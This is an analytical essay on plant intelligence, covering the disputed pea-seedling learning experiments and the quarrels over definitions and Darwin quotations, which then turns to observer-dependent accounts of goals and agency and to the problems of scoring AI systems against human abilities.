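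Gagliano and colleagues called this the first unequivocal evidence of associative learning in plants. Their statistics show a clear difference between the seedlings that had the fan and the controls. But the fan could also produce a difference merely by disturbing the seedlings' growth toward the last light. If they then grew into either arm at random, about half would go the "learned" way. Of 26 seedlings, 17 did, and chance alone would produce a result at least that high about 8 percent of the time. Adding the second experiment's daytime group brings the total to 28 of 44, which lowers the probability to about 5 percent. (These probabilities are recalculated from the published percentages.) The evidence that the seedlings did better than chance is therefore borderline.

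The researchers had checked that a fan did not attract or repel seedlings when there was a light on both arms. This doesn't rule out that a fan changes the effect of an earlier light. To test that, they would have needed to expose some seedlings to the fan and the light at unrelated times during training, then to the fan alone on the last day.

### The replication and the reply

In *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (2020), the plant biologist Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with 203 seedlings in the four main groups and tightened the scoring. In the original study, one of the two experimenters scored the plants while the other, who had set up the test, wrote down the results. In the replication, an outside observer scored the plants in random order after the fans and lights had been removed.

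The fan made no significant difference, whichever arm it had shared with the light. But the controls showed only a slight tendency to grow toward the last light, whereas all of the controls in 2016 had grown toward it. About 40 percent of the plants grew too fast or too slowly to reach the fork on the right day and were left out.

In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2020), the original team replied that Markel's protocol was unsuitable. Pavlov could teach a dog to salivate at a sound only because food already made it salivate. If the light did not reliably attract the seedlings, they had no existing response to associate with the fan. The team suspected that stray light had interfered, because Markel's mazes stood close together in a small cabinet, while their own had stood about 20 cm apart in a dark room.

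This is a fair objection to treating the replication as a disproof. However, Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, pointed out that the original experiment's controls are more surprising than the replication's. Experiments on phototropism usually light seedlings from one side for three hours or more, and dark-grown *Arabidopsis* seedlings have barely started to bend after one hour. The peas had only an hour of light at a time, from a steep angle, after earlier sessions in which it often came from the other side. Yet every control in the 2016 experiment grew toward the last light many hours later. Markel accepted that the closer spacing had let in more background light, but argued that most of it came from inside each plant's own maze. Markel also conceded to reviewers that the replication should have included a group with a light that stayed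 on one side. Such a group would have helped explain why the seedlings responded so weakly.

Other differences between the two experiments may have mattered, including the variety of pea. In *Associative learning in plants*, Cvrčková and Konrádová noticed that the seedlings had also grown under different lamps before training, white fluorescent tubes in one experiment and red and blue LEDs in the other. Such a difference can change how plants respond to light. They left the question of learning open, but added that if the effect depends on such details, it may matter little in nature.

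No independent laboratory seems to have reproduced the pea result since then. FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only Markel's attempt. *A case study of learning in plants*, by Ponkshe, Calvo and colleagues, describes their efforts to repeat the experiment and eleven problems that researchers must solve first, from germinating and transplanting the seedlings to designing the apparatus. Calvo is a prominent defender of plant intelligence, so hostility to the idea is unlikely to explain the difficulties.

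*Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* describes an experiment that exposed tomato plants to ultrasound and drought together. When one of the two stimuli came alone five days later, the activity of certain genes resembled the response to the other. The paper presents this as support for the pea study. The result could reflect associative learning or only general sensitization to stress, and it can't show whether peas learn to follow a fan.

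No experiment has yet reliably shown that pea seedlings learn by association. The original experiment was small and lacked an important control, and the larger one did not reproduce the response that the learning was supposed to build on.

### Responses that look like choices

Some experiments test for choice instead of learning. A plant shaded by its neighbours can grow taller than they are, grow sideways to get away from them, or make thinner, broader leaves that work better in shade. In 2017, Michal Gruntman and colleagues studied how creeping cinquefoil, *Potentilla reptans*, responds to different kinds of neighbours, which they imitated with strips of transparent green filter so that they could vary height and density separately. The plants grew tallest among short, dense imitation neighbours, which they had some chance of outgrowing. Their leaves had the most area for their weight among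 tall, dense ones, and they tended to spread sideways the most among tall, sparse ones.

Each response suits its situation, and together they look more like a choice than a seedling's bending does, since the seedling settles at an angle between two directions. But a plant could produce the same pattern without choosing. Height, leaf thickness and sideways growth might each depend on light differently, so that each peaks in a different setting. Experimenters could test this by gradually changing the strips from one arrangement to another. If one response suddenly replaced another, especially if each suppressed the others, "choice" would be a more apt word than if all three changed smoothly.

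Efrat Dener and colleagues reported in 2016 that pea roots are sensitive to risk. They divided the roots of each plant between two pots with the same average level of nutrients, one constant and the other variable. When the average was low, the plants grew more roots in the variable pot, and when it was high, they grew more in the constant one. Theories of risk in animals predict the same behaviour. If a plant needs 3 units of nutrients to survive and the constant pot supplies only 2, it will die there, but a pot that supplies either 0 or 4 with equal probability gives it an even chance of surviving. If the constant pot supplies 8, the plant can survive there without taking a risk.

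The roots could follow this policy without comparing risks. Suppose that a root grows by 0, 1 and 6 mm a day at nutrient levels of 0, 2 and 4. It then grows 1 mm a day at a constant level of 2, but an average of 3 mm if the level alternates between 0 and 4. Suppose also that growth levels off when nutrients are plentiful, so that the root grows by 9, 11 and 11.5 mm a day at levels of 6, 8 and 10. It then grows 11 mm a day at a constant 8, but an average of only 10.25 mm if the level alternates between 6 and 10. A root that responds only to the current level will therefore grow more in the variable pot when nutrients are scarce and more in the constant one when they are plentiful. Dener and colleagues recognized that such effects could explain part of their result.

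In another experiment, pea plants grew more roots where nutrients were scarce but increasing than where they were more plentiful but constant. This need not mean that the plants anticipated the future, since *E. coli* also responds to whether conditions are improving and needs only a few seconds of memory to do so.

The psychologist Umberto Castiello has filmed pea tendrils moving toward a support. *Plant Intelligence from a Comparative Psychology Perspective* (Castiello, 2023) reports that before touching a support, the tendrils open by an amount that depends on its thickness, much as a person's hand opens to fit an object it is about to grasp. They also move more slowly when the support is harder to grasp. These adjustments suggest that the plant receives information about the support from a distance. But adjusting a movement to a measured thickness doesn't require considering alternatives.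 Improvement after failed attempts would be better evidence of learning.

### Two definitions and their critics

Anthony Trewavas's case for plant intelligence doesn't depend on the pea experiment. He defines intelligence as adaptively variable behaviour during an individual's lifetime. In *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* (Trewavas, 2026), he says he took the definition from a 1974 book by David Stenhouse, who wanted to contrast flexible behaviour in animals with supposedly rigid instinct. One of his examples is *Polygonum*, a weed that grows far more roots in dry soil and broader leaves in shade. These changes happen within one plant's lifetime and presumably help it survive, so they are intelligent by his definition.

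Trewavas also cites a dictionary that defines intelligence as the ability to perceive something and understand its meaning. He takes the "meaning" of dry soil to be its significance for the plant's survival, and the growth of extra roots to be evidence that the plant has understood it. But if responding usefully is enough for understanding, every living thing counts as intelligent. Trewavas would probably not object, since he writes that "life itself is intelligent". Such a broad definition may be useful for contrasting life with rivers and rocks, but we would need another word for whatever distinguishes a rat from a plant.

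The ecologists André Kessler and Michael Mueller proposed a somewhat narrower definition in 2024. They call an organism intelligent if it solves problems in pursuit of a goal, using information from its environment. Their main example is goldenrod. When beetle larvae eat its leaves, it responds differently depending on whether other plants are nearby, which it can detect from the far-red light they reflect. The definition requires a plant to use information about its circumstances, not just respond usefully. But much depends on what counts as a problem. A seedling that grows toward a window uses information about light to get more of it, so it seems to qualify unless we also require it to try something new when its usual response fails.

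Critics of these ideas have often attacked a slightly different idea. In 2007 Amedeo Alpi and 35 other scientists published a letter objecting to the new field of "plant neurobiology", on the grounds that plants have no neurons, synapses or brain. In *Plant intelligence dux*, Trewavas (2024) says the letter did not discuss intelligence. He wrote to most of the signatories asking why they had signed. Only four answered, and two of them called the affair a spat that would soon fade.

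A second group of critics, led by the plant physiologist Lincoln Taiz, argued in 2019 that plants are not conscious. Mongabay's *Are plants conscious* (2019) summarizes their main argument, that consciousness requires a structurally complex brain and plants have nothing like one. The critics also questioned the *Mimosa* and pea experiments. Monica Gagliano, who led both, answered that researchers should not apply criteria for animal consciousness to plants uncritically. Trewavas's definition of intelligence doesn't mention consciousness, so a plant could meet it even if Taiz and his colleagues are right that plants aren't conscious. Their doubts about the experiments are more relevant to whether plants are intelligent, at least if intelligence requires learning.

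Rosciglione takes a middle position. She accepts nearly all the findings about roots, leaves and hormones that Trewavas accepts, but rejects plant intelligence in the strong sense of conscious, representational or deliberate problem solving. She prefers to describe what plants do as adaptive regulation spread throughout the organism.

### The quarrel over Darwin

The dispute extends to what famous scientists thought about plants. In 2024 the historian Sharon Kingsland and Taiz accused defenders of plant intelligence of misusing historical sources, including by altering quotations and relying on fake ones. Trewavas, one of their main targets, published a rebuttal later that year.

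At the end of their 1880 book on plant movement, the Darwins wrote that the tip of a root "acts like the brain of one of the lower animals". Supporters of plant neurobiology often cite this remark as an early version of their view. Trewavas complains that critics blur the difference between being a brain and acting like one. He is right that Darwin was only drawing a comparison, but that is also why the remark gives little support to plant intelligence. Darwin had noticed that the tip detects a stimulus and another part of the root bends. As in grass seedlings, a travelling hormone can produce this response without any thinking at the tip.

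Trewavas quotes Frits Went, who first extracted auxin, and Kenneth Thimann as writing in 1937 that plants show "a kind of intelligence" in their tropisms, because the movement later benefits them. Kingsland and Taiz deny that the two men seriously thought plants were intelligent. Trewavas replies that they left out the next sentence, where Went and Thimann say that plants' sensitivity explains why people have so often stressed the parallel between plants and animals. That sentence shows that Went and Thimann took the parallel seriously, but not that they thought plants learned or reasoned, since the only reason they gave was that tropisms are useful.

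Kingsland and Taiz clearly have the better case on one point. Trewavas twice attributed to Darwin the statement that intelligence is based on how efficiently a species does what it needs to survive. He now says that this is a fair summary of Darwin's view and that whether Darwin wrote those words is irrelevant to him. But readers naturally take a quoted sentence to be what the person wrote, so whether Darwin wrote it matters a good deal to anyone trying to find out what he thought. Trewavas also admits that he sometimes changed a remark by the geneticist Barbara McClintock, who had put "thoughtful" in quotation marks when she applied it to cells. He removed the marks and sometimes replaced "cell" with "organism".

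The summary of Darwin is doubtful too. Trewavas bases it on Darwin's study of earthworms, which drag leaves into their burrows. Darwin found that they usually pull pointed leaves in by the point, and concluded that they have some intelligence. His friend George Romanes had told him that we can safely infer intelligence only when an individual profits from its own experience, and Darwin argued that a worm does so if it tries one way after another until it succeeds. This test is stricter than efficiency in surviving, and a seedling that bends the same way every time would fail it. Darwin also warned in the same discussion that it is difficult to judge whether intelligence is involved, since "even plants might sometimes be thought to be thus directed".

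Careful reading can settle most of these questions about quotations, but not whether plants are intelligent, because Darwin had far less evidence than we do about how plants work. Trewavas himself says he doesn't depend on historical figures.

### The same examples, opposite verdicts

Khattar, Calvo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence*, surveyed scientists and graduate students who work on plants. Asked directly whether plants are intelligent, 69 percent said yes, 20 percent said no and 12 percent said it depends on the definition. Respondents also rated short descriptions of plant behaviour, including the *Mimosa* and pea experiments.

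Respondents disagreed widely about the same descriptions. On a scale from 1 (not intelligent) to 6 (very intelligent), 26 percent gave the pea seedlings a 1 or 2, while 37 percent gave them a 5 or 6. The survey took place in 2019, before Markel's replication, and presented the original result as fact. Of the 45 people who gave reasons for their rating, only four expressed concern about the study. Some respondents thought learning, memory and making associations are forms of intelligence, while others thought they are not enough. More data about peas would not resolve this disagreement, because the two groups disagree about what such data would mean.

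Khattar and colleagues found no link between people's opinions and their profession or their familiarity with the idea of plant intelligence. Opinions were more closely linked to other beliefs. Of the 54 people who disagreed that talking or singing to plants has no effect, 41 were in the half of the sample that gave plants higher ratings, compared with 12 of the 46 who agreed.

The survey also included two descriptions that the researchers did not consider examples of intelligence. In one, scientists sprayed tomato leaves with a chemical that made caterpillars eat each other. Only two respondents separated these from the others as the researchers intended. The researchers suggest that people need training to recognize the difference. The difference may also not be very clear, or respondents may have had a different definition in mind.

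About a third of respondents called an animal's behaviour intelligent but not the supposedly matching behaviour of a plant. This may reflect prejudice against plants, or differences between the examples, which weren't well matched. The macaques were described as remembering exactly where food is, while the description of the climbing vine included no such memory, so a reader could reasonably rate the two differently.

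The survey is better evidence of how people disagree about plant intelligence than of how many take each side, so we should not treat the 69 percent as the opinion of plant scientists in general. The researchers emailed more than 1,500 people and received about 150 responses, some of them through open invitations, including one on the website of a plant neurobiology laboratory. People who already liked the idea of plant intelligence were probably more likely to answer. Respondents also read a short essay introducing the idea before they began.

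### What each side would have to show

Experiments could settle much of the dispute about learning. For the peas, researchers would first have to find conditions in which the last light reliably determines where untrained seedlings grow, ideally with the original variety and lamps. They would then need a comparison group that receives the fan and the light at unrelated times, and an observer who doesn't know which plants were trained. If trained seedlings grew where the fan predicted light clearly more often than the comparison group did, in several laboratories, it would be hard to deny that peas can learn by association. If they didn't, even though untrained seedlings responded to the light as expected, defenders would have to give up the pea result, but they could still look for learning in other plants. The remaining question about *Mimosa* is much easier to answer, because experimenters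 need only compare how trained and untrained plants respond to the first few drops after a month.

Evidence that plants learn would not persuade someone who thinks that learning isn't enough for intelligence, and a lack of such evidence would not trouble Trewavas. To defend his broad definition, he would have to show that it is fruitful in Carnap's sense, meaning that it leads to general truths about bacteria, plants and people that biologists would miss if they spoke only of adaptation. He points out that plant and animal cells both use calcium to pass on signals and that both can store traces of past events. These are real similarities, but biologists can study them just as well without calling them intelligence. Kessler and Mueller would have to explain how solving a problem differs from responding usefully to a combination of signals, and then find plants that solve problems in that sense.

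If the critics define intelligence so that it requires neurons, no experiment on plants could count against them, and they would have to justify that definition by showing that neurons make the important difference. That is harder to argue now that we know a single cell such as *Stentor* can habituate and may even learn by association. If the critics instead require an ability, such as associative learning or planning, they should say which one before the next experiment and accept the result if a plant has it.

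## Whether the line lies in the system or in the observer

Many definitions of intelligence mention goals. Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent achieves them, and James looked for systems that reach the same goal by different means. But we can't observe a goal, so when a seedling bends toward the light, we have to decide whether it was trying to reach the light or whether the light simply made it bend. If that decision is up to us, the line between simple and intelligent response may be too.

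### The thermostat's three beliefs

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that even very simple machines could have beliefs and goals. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he ascribed three beliefs to a thermostat (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no beliefs to it about anything else, including whether the heating is on.

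The philosopher John Searle found this ridiculous. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints his story of asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed and getting the three beliefs in reply. But McCarthy's claim was more modest than the story suggests. He admitted that the example was partly a provocation, and that people can understand thermostats well without ascribing beliefs to them. He thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

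When the upstairs of his house became too hot, McCarthy wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was too cold. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve. He could have asked the same questions in a house with quite different thermostats, because thermostats differ more in how they measure temperature than in what we can say they believe. McCarthy also preferred to ascribe only as many beliefs as were needed to explain a system's behaviour, so he would ascribe none to a stone, because it does nothing.

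### Patterns and predictions

Daniel Dennett built a general theory on the idea that such descriptions are useful. We can predict what a system will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, a strategy he called the intentional stance. If someone throws a brick at a person, we can easily predict that the person will duck, but nobody could predict it by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from nerve to nerve.

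This seems to put beliefs and goals in the mind of the observer. Dennett (1991) replied in *Real Patterns* that the observer finds a pattern that is really there. Suppose we send someone a picture made of 900 black or white dots. We can always use 900 bits, one for each dot. If the dots form five black bars with a few flaws, we can use far fewer bits by describing the bars and listing the flaws. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

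One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement of cells can carry out any computation, so some arrangement could play chess. We could predict its next move with certainty by applying the rule repeatedly to trillions of cells. Or we could assume that it wants to win and work out the best move in our heads. The second method takes far less work, but it sometimes fails, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break it, and it would not work at all on a random grid.

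*Dennett y el realismo fisicista* recounts Dennett's reply to an objection from Robert Nozick. Dennett argues that even an alien who could calculate every physical cause would miss something real by ignoring beliefs and desires. For example, the alien could calculate the future of two chess programs made of completely different cells without noticing that both were about to make the same move.

Dennett's test for a real pattern is whether people can make money by betting on it. The patterns astrologers see in people's lives fail this test, because astrologers have not got rich by betting on them.

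McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, but he did not explain what it takes to have a goal. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, used Dennett's idea to fill that gap. According to Matuschak's notes in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton's answer is that a system seeks a goal if we can understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. A house's residents do best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm, while a technician repairing it usually does better to think about its parts. On this view, the thermostat has a goal from the residents' perspective but not from the technician's, and neither is mistaken.

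### Weighing a device against an agent

"Useful" is a vague word, and Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, replaced it with a calculation. Their observer compares two hypotheses about a system. If it is a device, a rule connects its inputs directly to its outputs. If it is an agent, it does whatever best serves some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. Bayes' rule then gives the odds:

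odds of agent to device = starting odds × P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device).

Orseau and colleagues start with even odds.

Suppose a toy robot can move north, south, east or west on a grid, and there is a lamp to its east. The device hypothesis is that it tries to move east with probability 0.9, whatever is in the way, and in each other direction with probability 1/30. The agent hypothesis is that it takes the next step on the shortest open route to the lamp with probability 0.9, and each other step with probability 1/30. The robot moves east three times. These moves have the same probability under both hypotheses, so the odds are still even, although the robot seems to be heading for the lamp.

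Now we block the robot's path with a wall, and the shortest way round starts with two steps north. If the robot takes them, each step multiplies the odds in favour of the agent by 0.9 ÷ (1/30), or 27, so they rise to 729 to 1. If it pushes against the wall twice instead, the odds become 729 to 1 in favour of the device.

An observer who initially thought devices were a thousand times as common as agents would still slightly favour the device after the detour. A second detour like the first would make this observer favour the agent, at about 530 to 1. More evidence can therefore overcome a difference in starting odds, but it can't make up for a hypothesis the observer left out. A device that turns north whenever something blocks it would be as likely as the agent to make both detours, and we could tell them apart only with a wall whose shortest way round was to the south.

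Orseau and colleagues ran similar tests with a triangle that moved around a maze containing four coloured balloons. A device reacted only to the square in front of it and its own last move, while an agent tried to reach a balloon. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 for a device. When it went straight to a balloon, they were about 940 to 1 for an agent. In another run it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, but the odds for an agent were nearly 100,000 to 1, because this balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. Random movement was rated 92 percent likely to come from a device even though neither hypothesis described it well, because the method only measures which of the two descriptions is better.

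In one run the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. The description of it as a device is favoured by about a trillion to 1 if we assume that an agent never changes its goal, but the description of it as an agent is favoured by about 700 trillion to 1 if we allow occasional changes. Both calculations use the same moves, so the verdict depends entirely on what the observer counts as an agent. But the description that lets the agent change its goal predicts the moves far better than the other two, so an observer who leaves it out has missed the best description.

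The method also explains why people argue so much about thermostats. "Turn on the heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple, and they usually predict the same thing. A falling stone is easier to classify, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. The network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. It plays well without looking ahead at all. A full description of it as a device would be a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. A system can therefore be easiest to describe as an agent even if it never plans.

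Orseau and colleagues also describe a version that covers every device a computer could imitate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Its results depend on the reference machine, as Legg and Hutter's scores do. Another weakness is that one of the devices is a program that contains a goal and a method for planning how to reach it, and behaves exactly like the agent. The agent's lead can therefore never exceed a fixed limit, which depends on that program's length. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by also penalizing devices that take a long time to compute.

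### Four choices behind agency

In these calculations, the object and its inputs and outputs are already known. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that the observer chooses even these. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and require four properties, each of which depends on a choice. They call the set of four choices a reference frame.

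| Property | What the system must have | What the observer must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | A boundary between it and its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary |
| Source of action | Actions that begin in the system itself | Which causes and effects to include in the model |
| Normativity | A goal | Which goals count as meaningful |
| Adaptivity | Outputs that respond to inputs in pursuit of the goal | Which changes in behaviour count as adapting |

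The physicist Niels Bohr illustrated the first choice with a person using a stick, which we can treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. The same problem arose with search efficiency, *K*, where the amoeba's score depended on treating its sensors as part of it.

Whether the seedling adapts depends on how we define adapting. It bends differently in different light, so it adapts if any change in output counts. But it doesn't adapt if only a change in the rule counts, because the equation for its bending has fixed sensitivities to light and gravity.

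Abel and colleagues call all these choices arbitrary. Their best argument is that we can describe any system as pursuing a goal. We can say, for example, that a rock's goal is to roll down a hill. We can even suppose that a system values every outcome at zero, in which case whatever it does is as good as anything else it could do.

However, a goal that fits every possible behaviour equally well gives no reason to expect one behaviour over another. In the example of the robot and the lamp, a goal that assigns zero value to every outcome gives each of the four directions a probability of 1/4. The three steps east and two steps north are (0.9/0.25)⁵, or about 600, times as probable if the robot is trying to reach the lamp.

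Abel and colleagues would answer that a preference for goals that predict well is itself part of the reference frame. It is, but physicists also prefer theories that predict well, and we don't usually call physics arbitrary for that. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, and if that works, the choice is not arbitrary. They say that they have not yet defined frames exactly or proved their claim formally.

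We can test some differences between systems by experiment. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts an idea from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, that an agent would change its policy if it knew that its actions had different effects. Suppose we rewire a thermostat so that its signal for heat starts the air conditioning. In a cold room, it will keep signalling for heat while the room gets colder. A person with the same switch would soon notice and try the other position. Kenton's group accepts that the answer depends on which variables we include in the model. But once we include the switch and the temperature, what happens next doesn't depend on the observer.

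### Intelligence in the eye of the beholder

Levin's *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) proposes a way to compare very different kinds of mind. *Overview and core tenets* quotes Levin's view that estimates of a system's intelligence "say as much about the observer and their limitations" as about the system. On this view, someone who sees only flickering cells where another person sees a game of chess has failed a kind of intelligence test.

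An observer can also read too much into a system's behavior. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot programmed to fire a laser at anything that looks blue. It would fire even at a blue hologram, which a laser can't destroy, so a desire for less blue in the world doesn't fully explain its behavior. We could say that it wants less blue except where there are holograms, but the essay compares such repairs to overfitting, drawing a curve so complicated that it passes through every point. The program is a simpler description of the robot and predicts its behavior better.

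Levin thinks some descriptions are better than others, depending on the job. Levin's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* advises against hiring an orthopaedic surgeon who doesn't think the body works as a machine, or a psychotherapist who does. Practical results can show that a description is wrong for the job, as when a surgeon tries to heal a broken leg by talking to it. Closer To Truth's *Levin's Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a summary that Levin checked in July 2026, likewise reports that researchers have to detect minds by experiment.

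The archaeologists Abigail Desmond and Michael Haslam argue in *What is intelligent life?* that intelligence is a label for a mixed collection of abilities, such as using tools, planning and communicating, that helped our ancestors survive. In their account, people evolved to look for these abilities in each other because someone who noticed how a neighbour had escaped from a leopard could do the same. They think we see intelligence when somebody solves a problem in a way that surprises us, and that we apply a human standard when we see it in other species.

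Their account explains well why people keep changing their minds about what counts as intelligent. *Portia* spiders can plan a roundabout route to their prey and follow it even when the prey is out of sight. This surprises us, so we call them intelligent, but we may stop once we understand how they do it. Chess similarly lost its status as a sign of intelligence after computers beat grandmasters. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described this tendency as the belief that "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

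The argument is much weaker as a case that there is nothing in the spider to measure. Desmond and Haslam themselves point out that the spiders were doing the same thing before anybody noticed. We can count how often they reach hidden prey, and that number won't fall when we stop being surprised. Something we evolved to notice can still be real. Our sense of warmth evolved too, and we can measure temperature with a thermometer. Desmond and Haslam are more convincing when they warn against assuming that a sea otter can count because it uses tools.

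Intelligence has been compared to a rainbow, which appears only to someone in the right position with the sun behind them. Two people standing apart see it in different places. We partly choose how many colours to divide it into, but the laws of optics determine where each person sees it, and a camera in the same place would record it.

### How goals differ from velocities

A realist can accept that descriptions serve observers' purposes. Once we have fixed what an observer wants to know, and how much time, information and computing power they have, it is a fact that one description predicts better than another, or that they predict equally well. The resident and the technician can agree about which description suits each of them, and that they would swap descriptions if they swapped jobs.

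Millhouse (2021) offers a more strongly realist version of Dennett's theory, based on how hard it is to translate a system's physical states into the pattern we claim to see. A short program could turn the contents of a chess computer's memory into positions on a board. We could also translate a rock's vibrations into a game of chess, but the translating program would have to contain the whole game. A program's length depends on the reference machine, but no ordinary programming language would make the rock's program short enough for the rock to count as a chess player.

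Sometimes two descriptions may do equally well. Dennett imagined two observers, Brown and Jones, who have different theories of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both predict her behaviour much better than chance, but they are right on different occasions, and neither can improve by learning from the other's successes. Dennett thought that in such a case nothing more could determine which theory is true. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations of a person to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which would make choosing between them only a choice of unit. Dennett objected that Brown and Jones would sometimes make different predictions, whereas switching between Fahrenheit and Celsius never changes a prediction about whether ice will melt.

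McCarthy expected that two different descriptions would rarely fit the same machine equally well. He compared interpreting a machine to solving a cryptogram, a message in code, which hardly ever has two different solutions unless it is very short. Simple systems such as thermostats and seedlings do so few different things that more than one description fits them, which may be why we argue about their goals more than about whether people have goals.

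Abel and colleagues' term "reference frame" comes from physics, where velocity also depends on a frame. Changing the frame can change which of two objects is faster. Suppose two cars are travelling east at 60 and 100 km/h. Relative to a lorry going east at 90 km/h, the first car is moving backward at 30 km/h and the second forward at 10 km/h, so the first is faster. A police officer can still decide which driver to fine, because speed limits protect people on and near the road, so the officer measures speed relative to the road.

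The question "Is the thermostat pursuing a goal?" is incomplete, like "How fast is the passenger moving?", but it usually has a definite answer once we specify the observer. We can convert between the passenger's velocity relative to the train and relative to the ground by adding or subtracting the train's speed, but nobody has a similar rule for goals. If the residents do best to think of the thermostat as having a goal, we can't infer from that what will work for the technician. Physicists in different frames also agree about whether two trains will collide, while Brown and Jones can disagree about what Ella will do.

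Goals therefore depend on the observer more than velocities do, but they are arbitrary only in limited ways. We can use either of two descriptions that predict equally well. We also have to choose how much better a description in terms of goals must be before we call something an agent. That threshold is arbitrary, but it doesn't change which description is better.

A gardener who wants to know which way a seedling will lean can think of it as trying to reach the light. A botanist who wants to know the angle needs the equation, because the tip settles between the light and the vertical. We could add that the seedling is also trying to stay upright. But to predict how it will balance the two aims, we would need the same ratio of sensitivities that is already in the equation, so talking about aims would add nothing. The gardener and the botanist don't disagree, because they are answering different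 questions about the same plant.

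## What a measure needs before it can compare organisms with machines

The gardener and the botanist can describe the same seedling differently because neither is comparing it with anything else. Ranking a seedling, a crow and a language model requires one measure for all three. That measure must meet several conditions for the ranking to mean anything, and a test that works well on people may meet very few of them.

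### Saying what the measure is for

People often argue about whether an AI system has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) without agreeing on which abilities that requires. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI system as AGI if it matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its abilities. It takes its list of ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on how people's test scores correlate. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, so a system needs 100 points to count as AGI.

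| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues' project page gives no scores for later models. The two models they scored are now well behind the best, so the scores are useful mainly for showing how the measure works.

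The list suits its purpose, which is to test whether a machine has the abilities of an educated adult. Tests of human abilities are the obvious place to start for that, and it doesn't matter that a nutcracker would do badly on them. Hendrycks and colleagues left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure only mental abilities. A test of whether a robot could replace a plumber would have to include both.

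The equal weights are harder to defend. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) considers a system that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on memory storage. With equal weights, it ranks no lower than a system that scores 90 percent on knowledge and zero on speed, although being unable to retain anything new seems a more basic deficit than being slow. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They warn that a system with a total of 90 could still have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

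It also matters which people a system is compared with. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes a definition from Google DeepMind that compares AI with people who are skilled at the task. A system is "competent" if it beats half of them and "expert" if it beats 90 percent. A program that translates better than most educated adults but worse than most translators would do well by a definition based on educated adults and badly by DeepMind's. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that Hendrycks and colleagues also don't state whether performing when prompted is enough. A model that solved every problem put to it but never started anything on its own could apparently score 100.

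### What the numbers allow us to say

GPT-5's total is slightly more than twice GPT-4's, but this doesn't make it twice as intelligent. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens explained in 1946 that the conclusions we can draw from numbers depend on the type of scale.

| Scale | What we can say | What we can change freely | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | A is higher than B | Anything that keeps the order | Places in a race |
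| Interval | The gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D | The zero point and the unit | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | A is twice B | Only the unit | Length |

A day at 20 °C is not twice as hot as a day at 10 °C, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. On an ordinal scale, which gives only the order of the levels, even comparing averages can be unreliable. Suppose judges grade two animals on two tasks, from level 1 to level 4. One animal gets a 1 and a 4, averaging 2.5, and the other gets two 2s, averaging 2. If the judges number the same four levels 1, 10, 11 and 12, the averages become 6.5 and 10, and the second animal is ahead. So before we average ordinal scores, we need a reason to think the steps between levels are equal.

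The research group Epoch AI combines many AI tests into a single index, in which GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude Fable 5, a later model from Anthropic, scores 162.48. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had instead set them at 30 and 50, Claude Fable 5 would score 62.48. Claude Fable 5 would still lead GPT-5 by 12.48 points, about 62 percent of GPT-5's lead over the older model, but its score would be 25 percent higher than GPT-5's instead of 8 percent. Ratios of these scores are therefore meaningless, because they depend on which numbers Epoch AI chose to fix the scale.

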